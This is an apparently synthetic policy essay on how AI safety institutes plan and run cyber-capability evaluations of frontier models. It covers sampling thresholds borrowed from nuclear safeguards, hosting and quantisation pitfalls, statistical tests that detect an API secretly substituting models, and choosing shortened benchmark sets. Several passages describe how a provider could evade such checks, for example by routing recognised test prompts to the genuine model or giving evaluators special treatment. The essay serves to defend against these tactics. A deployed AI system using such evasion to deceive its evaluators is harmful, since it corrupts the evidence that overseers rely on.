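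Geist gives the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A cheat would need to take 15 of them to get 75 kg. Inspectors count all 100 assemblies but need to measure only five to have a 50% chance of detecting the theft.

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. In the example with 37 items, the exact chance of missing all five is 9.3%, so the error is small. The formula also assumes that every item holds the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho (1989) found in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is usually at least partly untrue, and suggested how to adjust the sample.

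To detect an emptied item, inspectors must pick it and their instrument must show that it is empty. The IAEA calls the chance of picking one the "selection probability" and the chance of recognising it the "identification probability". Inspectors who measure 37 containers with a faulty detector have a 90% chance of picking an emptied one but may have almost no chance of noticing that it is empty. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 had a similar problem.

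### A worked example for an AI institute

Suppose a company releases a model through its API and says it will publish the weights eleven days later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A national cyber defence agency must decide whether to tell hospitals and power companies to bring forward their security fixes, which would take three days. The agency and the institute agree on the following standard before testing begins.

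| Nuclear safeguards | What the institute and agency must decide | Their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | What ability would change the decision? | Completing "The Last Ones" in at least 20% of attempts, with 100 million tokens for each |
| Detection probability | What chance of missing that ability is acceptable? | 10% |
| Timeliness goal | When does a warning stop being useful? | Eight days after release |
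| False-alarm probability | How often may a much weaker model trigger the warning? | 15%, for a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts |

An evaluator can repeat an attack as often as the budget allows, so there is no fixed number of items N. An attack with a 20% success rate has a 0.8^n chance of failing n times in a row, which falls below 10% at eleven attempts. The simplest plan, running the attack eleven times and issuing a warning after any success, would also produce a warning in 43% of evaluations where the attack's success rate is only 5%, far more often than the agency will accept.

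Running 25 attempts and issuing a warning after three or more successes meets both targets. This test would miss a model with a 20% success rate 9.8% of the time, and a model with a 5% success rate would trigger the warning 12.7% of the time. The 25 attempts could use up to 2.5 billion tokens, or about 3,600 a second for eight days.

If the host can complete only ten attempts in time, the institute should not simply keep the rule of three successes, because it would then miss a model with a 20% success rate 68% of the time. Warning after a single success would reduce the chance of a miss to 11% but raise the false alarm rate to 40%. The agency might prefer the false alarms, since installing fixes early usually costs less than a successful attack on a hospital. It should make that choice before it sees the score.

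These figures also assume that the test brings out whatever ability the model has. If there is a 30% chance that a poor setup hides it completely, the chance of detection with 25 attempts falls from about 90% to 63%.

An institute that fixes its standard in advance can still report surprises. If the model fails the network attack but finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the institute should report this and say that it was not looking for it, since anyone who runs enough tests will eventually find something striking.

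### Where the comparison breaks down

The IAEA knows what it is sampling from because the country has declared how many containers it holds. Nobody has a list of every cyberattack a model might attempt, but the formula still works within a fixed benchmark. If a model could reliably solve 5 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, an institute that picked 16 tasks at random would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one of those 5. The sample would represent only ExploitBench, because the benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of real attacks.

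Significant quantities are also easier to define for plutonium than for AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium matters because of what someone could build with it. Nobody knows what success rate on a simulated network would make real attacks more common, so the 20% in the example is a judgement based on much less evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. It adds that research into the internal workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

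Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about adapting arms-control methods. They divide the task much as nuclear inspectors do, into checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, including security features built into AI chips, separate devices that monitor data centres, and protection for whistleblowers. But their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, and chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count. Much of the technology is also unbuilt or untested.

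Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors confirmed that a model scores below a limit on a risk test, governments would still need to work out whether the limit addresses the danger they care about. That is the hardest question for an institute, and even full verification would not answer it. Arms control can therefore guide how an institute plans a test, but it is not evidence that any particular score is safe.

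Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technical methods that don't yet exist. This is encouraging for governments willing to negotiate an agreement, but it doesn't help an institute in London or Washington that has no right to enter a data centre in Beijing.

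The lack of a treaty also affects how an institute should interpret silence. A country that refuses a required nuclear inspection gives others a reason to suspect a violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. A Chinese developer that ignores a British institute's questions may have broken no obligation. The institute can report that it lacked the information, but it should not treat the silence as evidence of a dangerous ability.

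Evaluators of open-weight models have one advantage over arms inspectors, who could not take a Soviet missile away for repeated test launches. An institute can copy the weights, repeat a test as often as its budget allows, and ask another institute to run the same test on an identical file. This partly answers the objection that AI lacks measurements others can check. Two institutes can confirm that a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, even if they disagree about how dangerous that makes it.

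Access under a treaty can also end, whereas a downloaded copy of a model remains available. INF inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the two sides eliminated the missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that ending the inspections left the treaty vulnerable to later Russian violations.

Standards can also become outdated. A declassified study released by the NRO, the US agency that operates spy satellites, found that the verification measures in the treaties of 1972 and 1974 were ones officials had judged adequate for weapons of the mid-1960s. AI is changing faster than missile design did, and a 20% success rate that would justify an emergency warning this year may be ordinary among downloadable models next year. When the agency and the institute first agree on a threshold, they should also set a date to review it, and they should avoid changing it while a test is under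 way.

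## Running the model and checking that it is the right one

Once an institute has agreed what score would matter, it has to run the model in a way that produces a score it can trust. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines if it has enough chips and sets up the software correctly. For a closed model, or an open one whose weights have not been released yet, it must usually send its tests to the developer and check that the answers come from the model it asked for.

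### Fitting a large model into memory

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters for any one token, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026), because it uses 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may use different experts.

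Moonshot published K3 at 4 bits. Quantising a finished model can make it worse, but NVIDIA notes that Moonshot used 4-bit weights in the later stages of training, which adapted K3 to that precision. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, rather than the 1.4 expected at exactly 4 bits per weight, because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits.

The table gives the smallest number of eight-chip Nvidia servers that could hold the weights, with no allowance for working memory.

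| Chip | Memory per chip | Memory per server | 16 bits (5.6 TB) | 8 bits (2.8 TB) | 4 bits (1.4 TB) | K3 as published (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B200 | 180–192 GB, depending on version | 1.44–1.54 TB | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An institute that budgeted for 1.4 terabytes might buy one B200 server and find that K3 did not fit. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the same minimum of 16 B200 chips and adds that K3 can "barely fit" on eight B300s. (vLLM is a serving engine, a program that loads a model onto the chips and answers requests.)

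A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. AMD estimates that when K3 runs on eight of its MI355X chips, the weights take up 191 of each chip's 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). One text of a million tokens takes up another 14.4. The remaining space could hold at most five more texts of that length, and fewer once the serving software's own memory use is counted.

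### Speed and engineering time

A model that fits may still run too slowly to finish the tests. A Hugging Face user ran K3 on 16 H200 chips shortly after its release. The model produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and about 147 tokens per second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

Suppose an institute used this setup for the 25 attempts at "The Last Ones" in the earlier example, with up to 100 million tokens each. Most of those tokens would be text that the model rereads at every step, so assume it writes only one million per attempt. The user's servers had working memory for about 309,000 tokens. If each attempt needed to keep 100,000 tokens in memory, only three could run at once. The user measured 30 tokens per second in total with four short requests running together. At that speed, the 25 attempts would take nearly ten days, longer than the eight days the agency in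 the example had.

Better hardware would help a lot. vLLM reached 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 newer GB300 chips, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large one checks them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack, because K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections.

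New models also take engineering time. The Hugging Face user first tried vLLM, but a bug made the weights take up 130 gigabytes of memory on each chip instead of the expected 98, leaving too little working memory. Doubling the number of chips reduced this only to 127. The user switched to another engine, SGLang, which worked after two more fixes, though each server restart took 13 minutes. An institute with a one-week deadline could lose much of that week to problems like these, so it should have engineers ready before the weights come out.

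### CAISI's check on GLM-5.2

CAISI's procedure for GLM-5.2 is a good example for other institutes. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips. It chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because it believed Z.ai served the 8-bit version to its own users. It used Z.ai's recommended settings for the length of texts and answers, the randomness of the output, the standing instructions and the amount of reasoning. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score.

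Reproducing a score catches serious mistakes, such as a damaged download, an unsuitable randomness setting or a length limit that cuts answers short. vLLM warns that a low score for K3 more often comes from truncated answers than from wrong ones. The check also gives some assurance that 8-bit storage has not badly damaged the model.

The check can miss smaller faults. CAISI did not state how close its score had to be to Z.ai's. Its GPQA-Diamond result was 91.4%, with a standard error of 2 points. If it had treated any shortfall of more than 4 points as a fault, it would have missed a real loss of 4 points about half the time. The check also relies on the developer measuring and reporting its scores correctly.

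A more serious weakness is that both benchmarks consist of separate questions, whereas a cyber evaluation may involve hundreds of steps and tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran an earlier model, Kimi K2, through Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and the engineer's copy produced 218. The engineer found three faults:

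- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply.
- An empty message earlier in the conversation put stray characters into the prompt.
- vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels did not follow a strict format.

A question-and-answer benchmark would probably have caught the missing marker, which also damaged ordinary replies. It would have been much less likely to catch the other two problems, which mostly arise when a conversation already contains tool calls. After the repairs, the copy made about 1,000 valid calls but also more than 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools that were not available. Moonshot's API prevents such calls with software that is not part of the weights. An institute that runs only the weights may therefore get a less reliable agent than Moonshot's customers do.

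vLLM's copy of K3 had a similar problem. It scored 93.9% on GPQA-Diamond but occasionally wrote tool calls that the software could not read, even though simple checks on the same setup worked. A team could therefore pass CAISI's check and still record an unreadable tool call as a failed attack.

Moonshot has published a broader check, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes its six parts. They test whether the host applies the right settings, how the model handles images, and whether it calls tools correctly. One part has the model write very long answers to mathematics problems, because quantisation damage and memory faults may not show up in short ones. Moonshot did not release the last part, a full coding task for an agent. The whole check took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, which is a reasonable amount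 of computing to avoid a misleading result.

For models without such a tool, an institute could add a short agent task on which the developer or another trusted tester has published a score. It should also check the logs to count how many tool calls fail and how many answers stop at the length limit. Japan's institute found its fault with GLM-5.3 by reading logs after a score looked suspiciously low. A fault that lowers a score by only a few points would be harder to notice, so it makes sense to read a sample of logs even when the score looks plausible.

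### The same weights on different hosts

An institute that relies on a third-party host may get different scores depending on which host it chooses. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers. The Decoder reported that scores ranged from around 80% at the best hosts to below 40% at the worst. That gap would be larger than most differences between rival models. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI warns that differences in setup and access make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark.

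Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics test differed by up to 9.5 points. Some of these differences come from quantisation or cost-cutting, and others from mistakes.

Even a careful host has to choose a serving engine, and the choice can affect results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues that changed only the engine and kept the weights, prompts, precision and chips the same. One model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 points across five engines. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 points. An institute could therefore report that a model's safeguards had weakened when only the engine had changed.

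Such large effects may be unusual. The figures in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) imply a typical variation of 2.7 points from the engine alone, or 4.4 points including random sampling and each engine's default settings. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that one small model scored ten points lower on one engine, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons. The engine matters most when two models have similar scores, which is also when officials are most likely to disagree about which is ahead.

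Differences between hosts can also bias comparisons between countries. Evaluators often run American closed models through the developer's own service and Chinese open models through another company. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says that the operators of several private benchmarks choose hosts that promise not to keep their data. If those hosts run the models badly, the Chinese models will look further behind than they are.

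One remedy is to test the host against a copy known to work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, runs the official weights and reports how much of that copy's accuracy each commercial host preserves. An institute could rent enough chips to run its own copy for a day, test it on a few hundred questions and a short agent task, and then choose a host whose results match. That would cost much less than running the whole evaluation on its own copy.

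### What the tokens cost

The price of tokens is often a minor constraint. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates from developers' list prices that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the three, would cost about $850. UK AISI ran the two open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

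These attempts are cheap because an agent rereads most of its earlier text at every step, and providers charge little for text they have already processed and stored. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million new input tokens cost $1.74, while a million stored tokens cost 1.45 cents. At those prices, 100 million stored tokens would have cost $1.45, so DeepSeek had presumably cut its prices by the time of UK AISI's estimate.

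Running a model privately can cost far more than using an API. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the API prices of K3's successor as $2 per million tokens of new input, 20 cents for stored input and $10 for output. An attempt that used 2 million new, 97 million stored and 1 million output tokens would cost about $33, and 25 attempts would cost about $840. Renting 16 chips for eight days at $4 per chip per hour would cost about $12,300. That is still a small sum for a government institute, which is more likely to be limited by time, staff and access to enough chips. The UK and US institutes had to shorten their K3 evaluation because of how the model was hosted.

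### What a foreign API exposes

K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern as K3. Franzen reports that Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days outsiders could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API.

Any question an institute sends to the API reaches the developer. If a government asks detailed questions about a particular pathogen or a flaw in its power grid, it reveals what it is worried about and perhaps what it knows. If the institute tests the model in a cyber range, the developer can also see the commands the model writes and the results it gets back, which together describe much of the simulated network.

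Held-out tests lose their value if they leak. A developer could train its next model on the questions, either deliberately or because it collects API traffic for training without checking where it came from. It wouldn't need the answer key, because experts or a stronger model could solve the tasks. The next model's score would then overstate its ability. A contract that forbids the company from keeping the data reduces this risk, but an institute usually can't inspect a foreign company's servers to check compliance. CAISI avoided the problem with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by using neither the developers' APIs nor outside hosts.

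The developer may also recognise the evaluator from an account in the institute's name, a government payment card or a distinctive set of prompts. It could then give the evaluator's account a stronger model, stricter filters or more computing time than other customers get. An institute can make itself harder to recognise by using ordinary commercial accounts, if the law and the terms of service allow it.

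Finally, the provider may not be running the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might substitute a smaller model from the same family, by accident or to save money. The provider may also change the model during an evaluation without changing its name, in which case the average score would not accurately reflect either version.

Resellers add to this risk. In a country that a developer does not serve, its models may be available only through unofficial "shadow" APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three of these services. On one, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed measurably from the official models' answers. An institute should not base a finding about a developer's model on a service like this.

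### Testing whether two services run the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to check whether an API is running the same model as a reference copy, such as downloaded weights. The evaluator sends the same prompts to both and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test needs many answers because a language model's output is partly random, so a single strange answer proves little.

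Their main test used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each from both sources. Each answer was up to 50 tokens long. To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. The evaluator then works out three averages:

- A: the matches between two answers from the reference copy
- B: the matches between two answers from the API
- C: the matches between one answer from each

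The evaluator measures the difference between the two sources as D = A + B − 2C. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If A is 20, B is 22 and C is 18, then D is 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the evaluator mixes the two sources' answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two groups, and recalculates D. The evaluator repeats this many times and treats the sources as different if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a D of 6 or more.

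With these sample sizes, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of a model. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions, but this is tolerable because they usually behave almost identically. When Gao and colleagues compared different models by the characters in their answers, the test always detected a swap between model families, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

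Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar, so institutes can afford to run it.

A test can detect a difference because the provider quantised the model, added a watermark or misapplied a setting, so a positive result does not prove that the provider swapped the model or that the service is less capable. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the gap in coding scores. An institute that gets a positive result should rerun some of its benchmark before deciding whether the difference matters.

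Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An institute that ran the test daily on an unchanged model for 30 days at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^30). It could use a stricter level, such as 1%, and repeat any positive test with fresh answers before acting on it.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider could save money by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. Gao and colleagues' test has great difficulty detecting this because most of the answers still come from the genuine model. If a share r of the answers comes from another model, the expected value of D is r² times its value for a complete swap, so at 10% it is only a hundredth of that value.

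*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The evaluator needs the claimed model's weights, which give the probability of each token in an answer. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. The score for a whole answer is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / expected standard deviation

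An honest provider may use a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness, which shifts all the answers' scores together. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It compares this count with a limit based on runs of the claimed model under many legitimate settings.

The test's developers tried it on 26 apparently honest services running two open-weight models, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 test settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no statistical power with the same number of requests in the settings where the developers compared the two. The requests for one check cost less than 16 cents.

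The method's worst failure involved an older release from the same family. The service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sent a tenth of ordinary user requests to Qwen3.6-27B on the developer's own platform. *API-TAIL* never detected this, even with 400 requests. When another company hosted the same older model, the method had a 69% chance of detecting the substitution with 200 requests. An institute should therefore not treat a passed test as proof that the newest version answered every request.

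Both kinds of test also depend on the provider treating the checking prompts like any others. A provider that recognised them could send them to the right model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that methods relying only on a model's outputs often fail against realistic substitution strategies. Cryptographic proofs that a provider ran a particular model would be stronger evidence, but they require the provider's cooperation and are very slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which proving a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes.

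A closed model has no public weights to compare with, which rules out *API-TAIL* and leaves three weaker uses of the equality test. An institute can compare today's answers with last week's to see whether the service has changed. It can compare answers from its own account with those from an ordinary customer's to see whether it is getting special treatment. If two cloud companies sell the same closed model, it can compare their answers. None of these comparisons can show which model is behind the API, but each can show that two sets of results should not be averaged together.

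### What to send and what to record

An institute should decide what it is willing to reveal before it opens an account. A possible policy is:

| Kind of test | Send it through a foreign API? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Yes | Treat high scores with caution, since the model may have trained on the tasks |
| Behaviour of the public service, such as refusals or political answers | Yes, because the service is what the test is about | Write new questions each time and assume the developer keeps them |
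| Held-out benchmarks | Only a small part that the institute is ready to lose | Never use that part again as unpublished material |
| Cyber ranges | Only a version built for this purpose | Remove anything that resembles a real government network |
| Questions based on classified or dangerous knowledge | No | Wait for the weights, or report that the institute did not test this |

The drawback of this policy is that an institute may have only public benchmarks to go on in the first days after a release, and developers' models tend to look best on those. It may reasonably use up part of a held-out benchmark if a minister needs an answer that week, but sending the whole benchmark would be harder to justify when the developer has promised to publish the weights within a fortnight.

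For an API test, the institute should record the exact time of each request, the address of the service, the type and country of the account, and the model name that the service returned. It should also record the full prompt and settings, the complete answer, the number of tokens, any error message, and the reason the answer ended, which shows whether the model finished its answer or reached the length limit.

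For tests on downloaded weights, the institute should record a digital fingerprint of the weight files, the numerical precision, the type and number of chips, and the name and version of the serving engine. It should also save the template that turns a conversation into the model's input. Moonshot repaired Kimi K2's tool calls partly by updating the template files on Hugging Face, so two teams with the same weights but different versions of the template could have got very different results.

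On an API, the institute should also run a short equality test before, during and after the evaluation, using the same 25 prompts. Each run adds 250 short answers. If the answers change between the first and second equality tests, the institute should report the results from each period separately and repeat the most important evaluation tests on the new version.

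## Choosing a shortened set of tests

An institute that is short of time, chips or access has to drop some tests, and which ones it drops can affect its conclusion. UK AISI and CAISI said they shortened their assessment of Kimi K3 because of the model's hosting setup, but did not say what the difficulty was or whether they had used Moonshot's own API.

### What the Kimi K3 assessment found

The institutes published results from two tests, ExploitBench and the cyber range "The Last Ones". The table includes the more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder and from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

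| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model ran code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

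ExploitBench gives credit for up to 16 milestones on each task, so K3 could score 32% without producing a complete exploit. "The Last Ones" also measures partial progress. It simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks, and the model begins with access to one of them. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included an attack route.

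The institutes' main conclusion was that K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent leading models. The scores support this, but as Shen points out, the institutes did not name the American models that averaged 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI had measured Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7%. By those figures, K3 was 44 points behind the best American models but only about six behind Opus 4.8. A hospital worried about attackers with ordinary commercial tools might care more about the smaller gap.

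The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the K3 assessment. The difference is more than three times the standard error in the earlier report, and the institutes did not explain it.

### What the institutes left out

For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used nine capability benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics. It also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model and how the model responded to malicious cyber requests and sensitive biological questions. The K3 results include only one of the nine benchmarks, ExploitBench. They also omit UK AISI's 96 shorter cyber tasks, which cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

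The institutes based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill. The institutes acknowledged this and gave K3 a wider margin of error, but one benchmark can miss large differences in other skills. In the GLM-5.2 report, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were less than three points apart on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

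No fuller test of K3 seems to have followed. UK AISI said in July that it intended to test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August, but it remained preliminary and still relied on ExploitBench for the overall score. In late November, UK AISI's publications list included no further assessment of K3.

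By then Moonshot had released a successor. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a leading American model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges. This result gives defenders more current information but does not fill the gaps in the K3 assessment.

### Committing to the tests in advance

An institute that chooses which results to publish after seeing them can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a Chinese and an American model are equally capable, and the measured gap on each of nine benchmarks has a typical chance error of 4 points. If the institute published only the result most favourable to the American model, it would report an American lead of about 6 points on average.

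CAISI said it had committed in advance to its overall set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro and had not selected them by their results. DeepSeek had more freedom to choose which benchmarks to report, and on those V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

UK AISI and CAISI did not say whether they chose the shorter K3 set before seeing any scores. They attributed the selection to hosting, which is a legitimate reason, but outsiders can't check when they chose the tests. An institute could avoid this doubt by giving another institute a dated list of its tests before testing starts. The list should rank the tests by priority and name the reference models, token budgets and number of attempts. If the host fails or the deadline arrives, the institute stops at the point it has reached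 on the list.

### Deciding which tests to keep

A short set should include held-out tasks, because public benchmarks alone may not show a gap between models. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro included two held-out benchmarks: PortBench, its own software test, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning tasks that a few outside organisations may have seen. On the six public benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, V4 Pro averaged 87.8%, about the same as the 87.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On the two held-out benchmarks, V4 Pro averaged 45% and Opus 4.6 averaged 61.5%.

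One possible reason for this difference is contamination, meaning that a model has trained on the test tasks. Another is that the six public tests were too easy to show a gap, since both models scored above 70% on all of them. Consistent with this, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public but hard. A large drop on held-out tasks is a good reason to distrust the public scores, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained on the tests.

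The institute also needs tasks that its reference models have already attempted. UK AISI used only 70 of its 96 shorter cyber tasks in its July comparison because older models had attempted those 70. It checked the shortened set by running all 96 with a larger token budget, and found that each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so solving one more of them would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

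Shared tasks help comparison only if the settings match. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, scaffold and token budget differ. An institute should therefore compare a new model's scores with those of other models run in its own setup. It should also rerun at least one reference model alongside the new one, which would reveal a shift like the one in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score.

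Tasks are most useful when their difficulty is close to the model's level. A standard measure of how much an evaluator can learn from a task about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the task. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time, so the evaluator would need about five of the easier tasks to learn as much as from one of the harder ones.

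The institute doesn't know in advance how capable a new model is, but it can start from the scores of earlier models. The table shows how an institute might use CAISI's GLM-5.2 report to cut down the nine benchmarks for the next Chinese model. The American models are Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Range of the three US models | Suggested use in a short set |
|---|---|---|---|
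| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1–57.2% | Keep |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4–70.5% | Keep a random sample |
| PortBench (held-out) | 41.7% | 60.7–80.1% | Keep, but wait for the weights |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.0–83.0% | Keep a sample, to cover science |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 81.0–89.6% | Add if time allows |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9–95.5% | Use only to check the setup |
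| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1–100% | Drop |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 96.4–97.7% | Drop |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.0–98.7% | Drop |

The institute would then have no results on mathematics, but these three tests barely distinguish the models any more. It should still keep a few tasks that any recent model can solve, because failures on those suggest a faulty setup like the one behind Japan's first GLM-5.3 score. A few tasks that no model has solved are also worth including, in case the new model can solve them.

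With the remaining time, an institute will usually learn more from running new tasks than from repeating old ones. Suppose it has time for 200 runs, and the model's chance of success averages 50% across tasks, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Running 40 tasks five times each gives a standard error of about 5.5 points, while running 200 different tasks once each reduces it to 3.5. The new tasks should cover several domains and different kinds of work within each. For example, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's shorter tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones".

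Repeating a task is worthwhile when the decision depends on how reliably a model can do it. The cyber defence agency in the earlier example wanted to know whether a model could complete a particular attack at least 20% of the time, which it could not learn from any number of other tasks.

### Estimating a score from part of a benchmark

CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks on V4 Pro. It reported a score of 32% and noted that this was imputed, or estimated from the tasks it ran. It used item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty from other models' results and the new model's ability from its results on the tasks it attempted. These two estimates are then used to calculate the model's chance of solving each remaining task.

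CAISI did not publish the number of tasks V4 Pro attempted, so the following figures are invented. Suppose it ran 60 of the 285 tasks and solved 24, and its estimated chances of solving each of the other 225 add up to 67. The imputed score is (24 + 67) / 285, or 32%. The success rate on the 60 tasks alone is 40%, which would overstate its performance on the full set if those tasks were easier than the rest.

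The method assumes that tasks that are hard for other models are also hard for the new one. If the new model is unusually good at cryptography and the sample contains few cryptography tasks, the imputed score will be too low. Refusals can also distort the score. UK AISI found that V4 Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. If an institute left out the refused tasks and imputed their results from the others, the score would include successes that ordinary users might not get.

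An institute should sample tasks at random within each difficulty level and publish the sample size. It should also give the imputed score a margin of error. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives one for every score in the table except V4 Pro's 32%. An imputed score is calculated from the tasks the model attempted, so an institute should not count it as additional evidence when estimating the model's overall ability.

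### Stopping a test early

An institute can also save time by stopping a test once more runs would add little. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool for this, called optstop. After each batch of runs, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true score with a chosen probability. It ends the test when the interval is narrow enough, or when further runs are barely narrowing it. It can apply these rules to repeated runs of one task and to a whole benchmark.

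*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten repeats, or roughly 2,000 runs. The target was a 97% credible interval no more than 5 points wide. Pilditch completed every run, then compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

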